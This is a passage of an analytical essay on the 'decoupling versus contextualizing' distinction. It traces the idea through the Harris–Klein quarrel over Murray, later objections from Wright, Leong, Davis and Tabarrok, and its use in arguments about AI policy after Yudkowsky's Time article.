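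Nerst's best reply is that Klein also used history in ways unrelated to causes. Klein's article, as Equitable Growth quotes it, calls the idea "America's most ancient justification for bigotry and racial inequality". This could be a reason for suspicion, since people have often believed the claim because it suited them, but it is weak evidence about whether the claim is true. Klein's further point, that the belief reduces white Americans' sense of responsibility, is about the belief's effects and is no evidence about its truth.

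Nerst's distinction fits some of what Klein said about history and misdescribes the rest. Klein added to the confusion by not separating his causal points from his moral ones. A complaint that the podcast never mentioned slavery can mean that it omitted a cause or that it was callous, and Harris, who already felt accused, had good reason to take it the second way.

### Harris's sympathy for Murray

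Harris took up Murray's cause because he saw a similarity between Murray's treatment and his own. This judgement concerns reputations, motives and sides, which a high-decoupler is supposed to leave out.

In a *Wired* essay published on 17 May 2018, Wright argued that tribalism consists mostly of ordinary cognitive biases that people cannot see in themselves, and that rage and contempt are only its visible part. He found confirmation bias in Harris's argument about upper-middle-class families, because Harris had accepted a convenient fact without asking what else might explain it. He added that Klein might be just as guilty, because Klein had looked for a flaw in an inconvenient fact and may then have too easily accepted the study he found.

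Wright's other examples show Harris using context selectively. In *The End of Faith*, Harris set aside poverty and occupation as causes of terrorism because many poor and exploited people never become terrorists. Wright replies that by the same logic smoking does not cause lung cancer, since many smokers never get it. When Harris discussed the 2014 war in Gaza, however, he said that Israeli soldiers who might have committed war crimes had themselves "been brutalized" by the fighting, and blamed this largely on the character of their enemies. He later added that the occupation had fuelled Palestinian rage, but still blamed Palestinian terrorism for making peace impossible. When women accused the physicist Lawrence Krauss, a fellow atheist, of sexual misconduct, Harris questioned the integrity of the website that reported the accusations and called the article an attack on atheism, though he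 thought some of the allegations were very likely true.

If Wright is right about these cases, Harris is not a consistent high-decoupler, because he considers circumstances when they excuse people he sympathises with, and the source of a claim when it threatens an ally. One would expect this from Stanovich's findings on myside bias.

Harris responded to the charge of tribalism in a 2021 debate with the anthropologist Chris Kavanagh by asking what his tribe was supposed to be, and said at the end that he was still waiting to hear its name (Wright, 2021, *What is Tribalism?*). This is a reasonable answer to Klein, who had named an identity, but not to Wright, whose argument is about biases and doesn't depend on naming a tribe. In *Sam Harris's Anti-tribalism Report Card*, Wright complained that Harris had confused the two criticisms. He gave Harris a D for understanding his opponents' point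 of view, because Harris so often calls them dishonest, but an A-minus for criticising his friend Bret Weinstein over Covid vaccines and an A-plus for defending Donald Trump against a misquotation. The last two cases are evidence that Harris can sometimes judge a claim without regard to sides.

A defender of Nerst can say that a high-decoupler expects claims to be judged in isolation but doesn't always manage to judge them that way. *The context is conflict* makes this point, saying that decoupling makes people upset about tribalism but not immune to it. The theory survives in this form, but it explains less. It can explain why Harris was so indignant when Klein brought up history and identity, but not which of the two men would judge the evidence more fairly.

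### The disagreement about the science

The quarrel began when three psychologists said that Murray's conclusion was wrong, and a difference in style cannot explain that disagreement. In their second article, quoted in Freethought Blogs' *The Harris-Murray two-step* (2018), they wrote that Harris, like Murray and Herrnstein, listed the reasons why heritability does not show that group differences are genetic, then drew conclusions "as if those reasons don't really matter".

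This criticism bears directly on the magic ritual. The psychologists accepted Harris's disclaimers but complained that he had not kept to them himself. A strict high-decoupler could make the same complaint, because someone who says "by X I don't mean Y" may not then argue as though Y followed.

The disagreement about the science may also have caused some of the disagreement about style. Harris thought the claims he had called settled were plainly true, so for him the only thing left to explain was why people attacked anyone who repeated them. Klein trusted experts who thought Murray's inference was unsupported, so he had reason to ask why people were still drawn to it.

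Nerst could answer that he was explaining the argument between Harris and Klein, neither of whom was an expert or took a firm position on the genetic question. He told Jarvis that their argument was "partly" about whether science can be judged apart from politics, so he allowed for other causes. The psychologists' first article was not purely scientific either. In July 2026, Harris discussed the controversy again with Harden, one of the article's three authors, in *Luck All the Way Down* (Harris, 2026). According to Summify's *Why Sam Harris Is Still Angry at Ezra Klein*, a machine-written summary of the episode, Harden had remembered the article as a scientific objection to Murray, but when she reread it she was unpleasantly surprised by how much of it criticised Harris for hosting him. If the summary is accurate, Harris had better grounds for feeling personally attacked than Klein acknowledged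 in 2017.

Nerst later told Jarvis that he felt he had overstated his case in the decoupling section, and that he had not thought much about the exact wording because his blog was small at the time. He disliked seeing people use the terms as weapons. He said that decoupling had become "a whole family of things", and that the question of whether politics is relevant to science was one of its more peripheral meanings. He thought the important difference was between the formal and exact, like program code, and the vague and sensory. Harris and Klein are poor examples of that difference, since both make their living by arguing in ordinary prose about politics and morals.

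Nerst also said that differences between people usually strike him as important because he is at one end of them. He loves tasks in which he can tell exactly what belongs to the problem, and finds it stressful when he cannot. He could therefore describe high-decouplers from his own experience, but low-decouplers only from outside. This may be why he grouped political journalists with poets, even though Klein was the one who cited figures on neighbourhood incomes in the emails.

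## How the distinction spread and the objections to it

Within three weeks of Nerst's post, two other bloggers had reworked the distinction. Jacob Falkovich made it part of a theory about politics, and Chris Leong turned it into two rules for conversation. Newspapers and magazines mostly repeated Nerst's version, but critics objected most sharply to Leong's.

### From a kind of person to a set of rules

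In *The context is conflict*, posted on 6 May 2018, Falkovich linked Nerst's distinction to the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between mistake theorists and conflict theorists. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with everyone a doctor arguing over what ails the state. Conflict theorists treat it as a war between groups with opposed interests. Falkovich thought that decouplers tend to be mistake theorists and contextualizers conflict theorists, because the context that matters most to contextualizers is whom a claim helps or hurts.

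He borrowed Alexander's example of whether the United States should quarantine travellers from countries with Ebola. This starts as a question for epidemiologists, but once Republicans support a quarantine and Democrats oppose it, people adopt their party's answer. That infuriates decouplers, who think all humans are on the same side against the virus.

The two distinctions are less closely linked than Falkovich suggested. One reader, who leaned towards both contextualizing and mistake theory, doubted that they correlate. Klein may be another example. He thought the history of racism belonged in any discussion of the IQ gap, yet he argued with Harris about neighbourhood incomes as though evidence could change somebody's mind.

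On 25 May Falkovich took the argument to Quillette, an online magazine that often published Harris's allies. He applied it to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of commentators that included Harris, Steven Pinker and Jordan Peterson. He described most of them as high-decoupling scientists, and their critics as journalists who almost never had a scientific background. That division doesn't fit the Harris–Klein dispute, because three academic psychologists wrote the first Vox article.

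Falkovich flattered the magazine's readers, but he also told them that the group had its own enemy tribe, progressives, and enjoyed attacking it. He recommended Alexander's exercise of imagining the politics of a question reversed. Liberals might say that genetic differences in IQ are pure bad luck and justify generous welfare, while conservatives might blame environmental causes such as single-parent families and hip-hop. If so, Klein's point that a belief in genetic differences weakens the case for social programmes depends on how American politics happened to develop and does not follow from the claim itself.

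Leong (2018) had posted *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* on 14 May on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better and often call themselves rationalists. Leong described two sets of expectations. Under decoupling norms, a speaker may reasonably ask others to consider whether a claim is true apart from its context and implications, and anyone who keeps raising them seems sloppy or evasive. Under contextualizing norms, listeners may reasonably expect the speaker to address certain implications, and a speaker who ignores them seems careless or evasive. The same person can follow decoupling norms in a philosophy seminar and contextualizing norms at a funeral. On this version, the question about Harris and Klein is what each was entitled to ask of the other.

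Falkovich had already called Klein a contextualizer. Leong preferred that word to "low-decoupler" because he wanted to avoid double negatives.

Leong gave the example of a world in which blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of everyone else. Under decoupling norms, it would be rude to object when someone says so. Under contextualizing norms, the remark could create a stigma, and the speaker should at least add that nobody ought to treat blue-eyed people as criminals. Leong thought either set of norms could become dogmatic. People can use true statements to destroy a group's reputation, and it is then reasonable to refuse to discuss those statements in isolation, but people can also dismiss almost anything as part of somebody's agenda. He wanted society to keep at least some places for decoupled conversation.

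### Why it caught on

Keer, whose post had given Nerst the idea, thought the distinction spread because he wrote a much clearer summary and attached it to "a noisily controversial argument-of-the-month", as she put it in *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones*. By the time she wrote her newsletter *April 2018*, the distinction had reached the Reddit forum for readers of Alexander's blog, where she thought the discussions were terrible.

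People on LessWrong liked Leong's version because it left out the controversy over race and IQ that had drawn attention to the idea, so they could use it without arguing about that subject. Raemon, a user who nominated the post for the site's review of the best writing of 2018, said that linking to the original political context in the middle of an argument would have been distracting. Raemon also valued the short label, which let people keep this difference in mind while thinking about the rest of a complicated quarrel.

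Vanity may also have helped the distinction spread. The Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that most of the discussion came from rationalists, who think of themselves as high-decouplers.

The press kept Nerst's division between kinds of people. *The New Science of How to Argue* (Singal, 2019), a profile of Nerst in *The Atlantic*, used the example of a since-discredited *Rolling Stone* story about a gang rape at the University of Virginia. Early doubters pointed to inconsistencies in the story. Others replied that people should reject such doubts outright because they fed a destructive belief that women invent rapes. The example is a very strong case for decoupling, because the truth of the story did not depend on what doubting it might encourage.

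In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that it is one thing to deplore eugenics on moral grounds and another to conclude that it wouldn't work in practice. Many people took him to be in favour of eugenics. Chivers (2020), on the website UnHerd, explained the row as a case of Nerst's magic ritual failing. Dawkins had said he did not mean to support eugenics, but low-decouplers still took him to be supporting it.

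Chivers applied the same idea to Andrew Sabisky, who had just left a job in the British government after journalists went through his old posts. Sabisky had written that much of the alarm about female genital mutilation in Britain looked like a "moral panic". Chivers read this as a claim about how rare the practice is there, and thought low-decouplers would hear it as a claim that the practice doesn't matter. He was less sure about separating Sabisky's skill as a forecaster from his views when deciding whether the government should employ him.

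A writer in The Critic, who had learned the term from the row over Dawkins, used "decoupling" much more broadly, to mean little more than thinking calmly. The writer noticed that many friends had married young, and suggested that high-decouplers are better at separating the case for a committed relationship from the fear of rejection.

### Davis's objection

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thought Leong had drawn a false dichotomy. In *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, Davis (2019) argued that everyone expects speakers to address some context and that people disagree only about which context is relevant.

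The argument uses the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of how people convey more than their sentences literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and will give neither more nor less information than the conversation needs. They then infer whatever must be true for the remark to be helpful. Grice called this implied meaning a conversational implicature. If someone says "I ate some of the cookies", listeners infer that some are left, because a person who had eaten them all would have said "all". If a guest asks where the washing machine is and the host says it's by the stairs, the guest infers that it works. A host who knows it's broken has misled the guest, even if the machine is by the stairs.

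Nobody is a decoupler about the washing machine. A host who told the guest to judge the statement in isolation would sound ridiculous.

Davis then put Leong's blue-eyed murderers into two conversations. In one, Della tells her aunt Judith that she is excited about her third date with a man who has beautiful blue eyes. Judith asks whether she is sure about this, since blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the usual rate. Davis roughly guesses that his eye colour might raise Della's chance of being murdered from one in a million to one in 500,000. That would double her risk but add only one in a million, and she has already learned a good deal from two dates about whether he is dangerous. By bringing up the murder rate, Judith wrongly implies that the danger is worth worrying about. Her mistake doesn't depend on the family's norms or on whether anyone wants to protect blue-eyed people from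 stigma.

In the other conversation, someone is making a documentary about murderers in prison, and a viewer asks why so many of them have blue eyes. The answer is that, in this example, blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of other people. If one person in ten had blue eyes, nearly one murderer in five would have them. The film-maker could hardly answer the viewer without mentioning the murder rate.

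Grice's theory can also explain Nerst's ritual of saying "by X I don't mean Y". The phrase cancels an implicature, as "in fact all of them" does in "I ate some of the cookies, in fact all of them". But cancellation works best when listeners can see another reason for saying X, as they can with a philosopher in a seminar on organ donation. Chivers noted that Dawkins never explained why he had suddenly brought up eugenics. His readers therefore supplied a reason themselves, which explains the row at least as well as a difference in thinking styles does.

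Davis also worried that once people accepted Leong's label "contextualizing norms" as describing a legitimate style, anyone who disliked a discussion could stonewall it by demanding one disclaimer after another. The label would make those demands look as respectable as reasonable ones. When Raemon praised Leong's post, Davis replied that stonewalling was basically the only use of the term Davis had seen. Raemon had met people who stonewalled this way, but none who cited the term while doing it.

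Davis admits having no theory of what makes a fact relevant, so the objection does not settle any actual dispute, but it does make disputes easier to argue about. Harris and Klein could have looked for evidence on whether segregation explains part of the IQ gap, whereas there is little to say to someone who simply has a different style.

Another LessWrong user raised a harder problem for Davis by pointing out that contextualizers often care about a statement's effects, whatever it implies. A true remark about murder rates may increase stereotyping even if everyone understands that the speaker opposes it. Grice's theory does not cover such effects, which were one of Klein's main worries about Murray.

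Leong replied that people can describe almost anything as a binary, a spectrum or dependent on context, according to how much detail they want. He still thought the spectrum was useful, because mathematicians lean towards decoupling and social scientists towards contextualizing.

Davis answered this with two imaginary partisans. Geraldine's coalition relies on green-eyed people and Paulette's on purple-eyed people. Geraldine demands a disclaimer whenever anyone says that green-eyed people commit more murders, but says nothing when someone remarks that purple-eyed people can't hear music. Paulette does the reverse. Both would have the same position on a spectrum of contextualizing, so their positions don't predict when either will object. Davis allowed that some people might consistently want more context than others, but did not think this was obvious. Wright's examples of selective context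 make Harris look more like Geraldine than a high-decoupler.

In September 2025 Leong posted a revised version on the Effective Altruism Forum. He now says in a footnote that the difference is "more of a spectrum than a binary", and he quotes Davis's objection in his list of further reading. In his example, the murderers are now people born in even-numbered years, perhaps because the earlier trait, eye colour, is too close to race.

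Leong also changed the definition of contextualizing norms. In 2018 they were about which implications a speaker should address, but in the revision they are about which statements are acceptable to make at all. The new definition covers the worry about consequences, but it also strengthens Davis's fear of derailing, since asking someone to keep quiet is a bigger demand than asking for a disclaimer. Leong gives no rule for deciding when a subject is too charged for plain statements, and says this takes wisdom. A commenter added that contextualizers, unlike decouplers, are not a single group, because there is only one truth but as many kinds of context as political aims.

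### Skills, habits and failures

Tabarrok (2024), in *A High Decoupling Failure*, begins by saying that the terms refer to "cultural norms, cognitive skills, or personal dispositions". People do use them in all three ways, which is a problem because each would call for a different remedy. If Klein lacked a skill, he could practise it; if he had a habit, he could notice it; and if he was following a norm, he and Harris could have agreed on a different one before recording. Evidence for one of these, such as the test scores that Constantin collected, is also not evidence for the others.

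Treating decoupling as a skill also makes one side look deficient. Singal blames "a failure to decouple" when people get angry at factual claims because of how others might interpret them. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Nerst first called decoupling a skill that low-decouplers lack, and revised this in a later post. The day after Chivers's article, the biologist Jerry Coyne used the term to criticize a scientist on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. She had called Dawkins a clown who supported eugenics, and had called Coyne a sexist for asking whether she had read what Dawkins wrote. Coyne accused her of "double 'low-decoupling'". He may have been right that she was unfair to them both, but the label added only a suggestion that something was wrong with how she thought.

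Considering context can be more rational than setting it aside. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post draws on the philosopher Neil Levy's work on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence is. If a trial finds that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, a sensible reader becomes less confident in the result after learning that the manufacturer paid for the trial. Who makes a claim, and why, can matter in the same way. Klein's doubts about Murray's think-tank career were partly of this kind, though they matter less once a reader can check the data directly.

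Tabarrok uses assisted dying to show that decoupling can also lead to errors. A high-decoupler compares two worlds that differ only in whether assisted dying is legal. If people's preferences are the same in both, an extra option can't leave anyone worse off, because people will choose it only if they prefer it to the alternatives. Tabarrok accepts this within the hypothetical, but asks how the law came to change. In a democracy somebody has to campaign for it, campaigns change attitudes, and attitudes to suicide depend heavily on culture. So the preferences that the high-decoupler assumes are fixed would change, and the cultural effect could be larger than the legal one. Tabarrok draws no conclusion about whether assisted dying should be legal, and still thinks that high decoupling is right far more often than not.

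His high-decoupler makes the same kind of mistake that Wright found in Harris's argument about upper-middle-class black families. Both treat a factor as constant because their arguments depend on its being constant.

### Arguments about AI policy

The fullest application of the distinction to AI is *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (Ngo, 2023), in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out to explain why people used to LessWrong get into trouble when they talk about policy. He argued that policy audiences hear a judgement about which outcome is worse as an endorsement of acting on that judgement. Posts about AI were still linking to Leong's definitions in July 2025, including one that summarised an exchange between the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan on the speed of AI progress.

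His example was the claim that, other things being equal, it is worse for a child to die in an accident than for an old person to be murdered. Philosophers who study which outcomes are better would not take this as support for killing old people to save children, but a policy audience might, unless the speaker ruled it out. Similarly, someone can think an outcome would be worse than a war and still oppose starting the war. They may have a rule against starting wars, or worry that endorsing one war makes others more likely. They may also hold power only because people trusted them not to use it that way, or think it wrong to act alone when many others disagree.

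Ngo thought policy audiences had bad and good reasons for listening this way. Politicians avoid decoupled statements because opponents can easily attack them. But such statements also make it easy to build a stereotype out of true but unrepresentative facts, or to steer a debate while "just asking questions". He left open how far the norms were a good idea, but advised stating qualifications explicitly. He compared this to the care people take on LessWrong before accusing anyone of bad faith. He also noted, as a partial exception, that people openly discuss the use of force between states in a way they would never discuss violence by individuals.

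The post appeared on 1 April 2023, within days of a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary, and wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to achieve this. Many readers thought he was recommending nuclear war, and the replies to Ngo were largely about whether those readers or Yudkowsky were to blame for that interpretation.

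One commenter denied that norms played any part and argued that most people cannot reliably hold two statements and the relation between them in working memory, so they hear "X would imply Y" as "X and Y". On this view, Yudkowsky's readers lost track of a complicated sentence about deterrence and replaced it with a simpler and crazier one. This is close to Stanovich's version of the idea, in which a limited capacity fails under load. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's sentence did not mention deterrence, so anyone who read it that way was supplying the context themselves. A third thought Yudkowsky could easily have avoided the trouble with a less vague phrase than "run some risk" and five minutes' thought about which sentences people would misread.

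Others suspected that critics understood Yudkowsky well enough and thought he was willing to go too far.

The commenters also discussed a tweet that he had deleted because he worried some people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike. Someone had asked him how many people are "allowed to die" to prevent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. As a ranking of outcomes, the answer follows from his belief that the alternative is human extinction. But the question was about what is allowed, so readers had reason to take his answer as a view about what governments may do.
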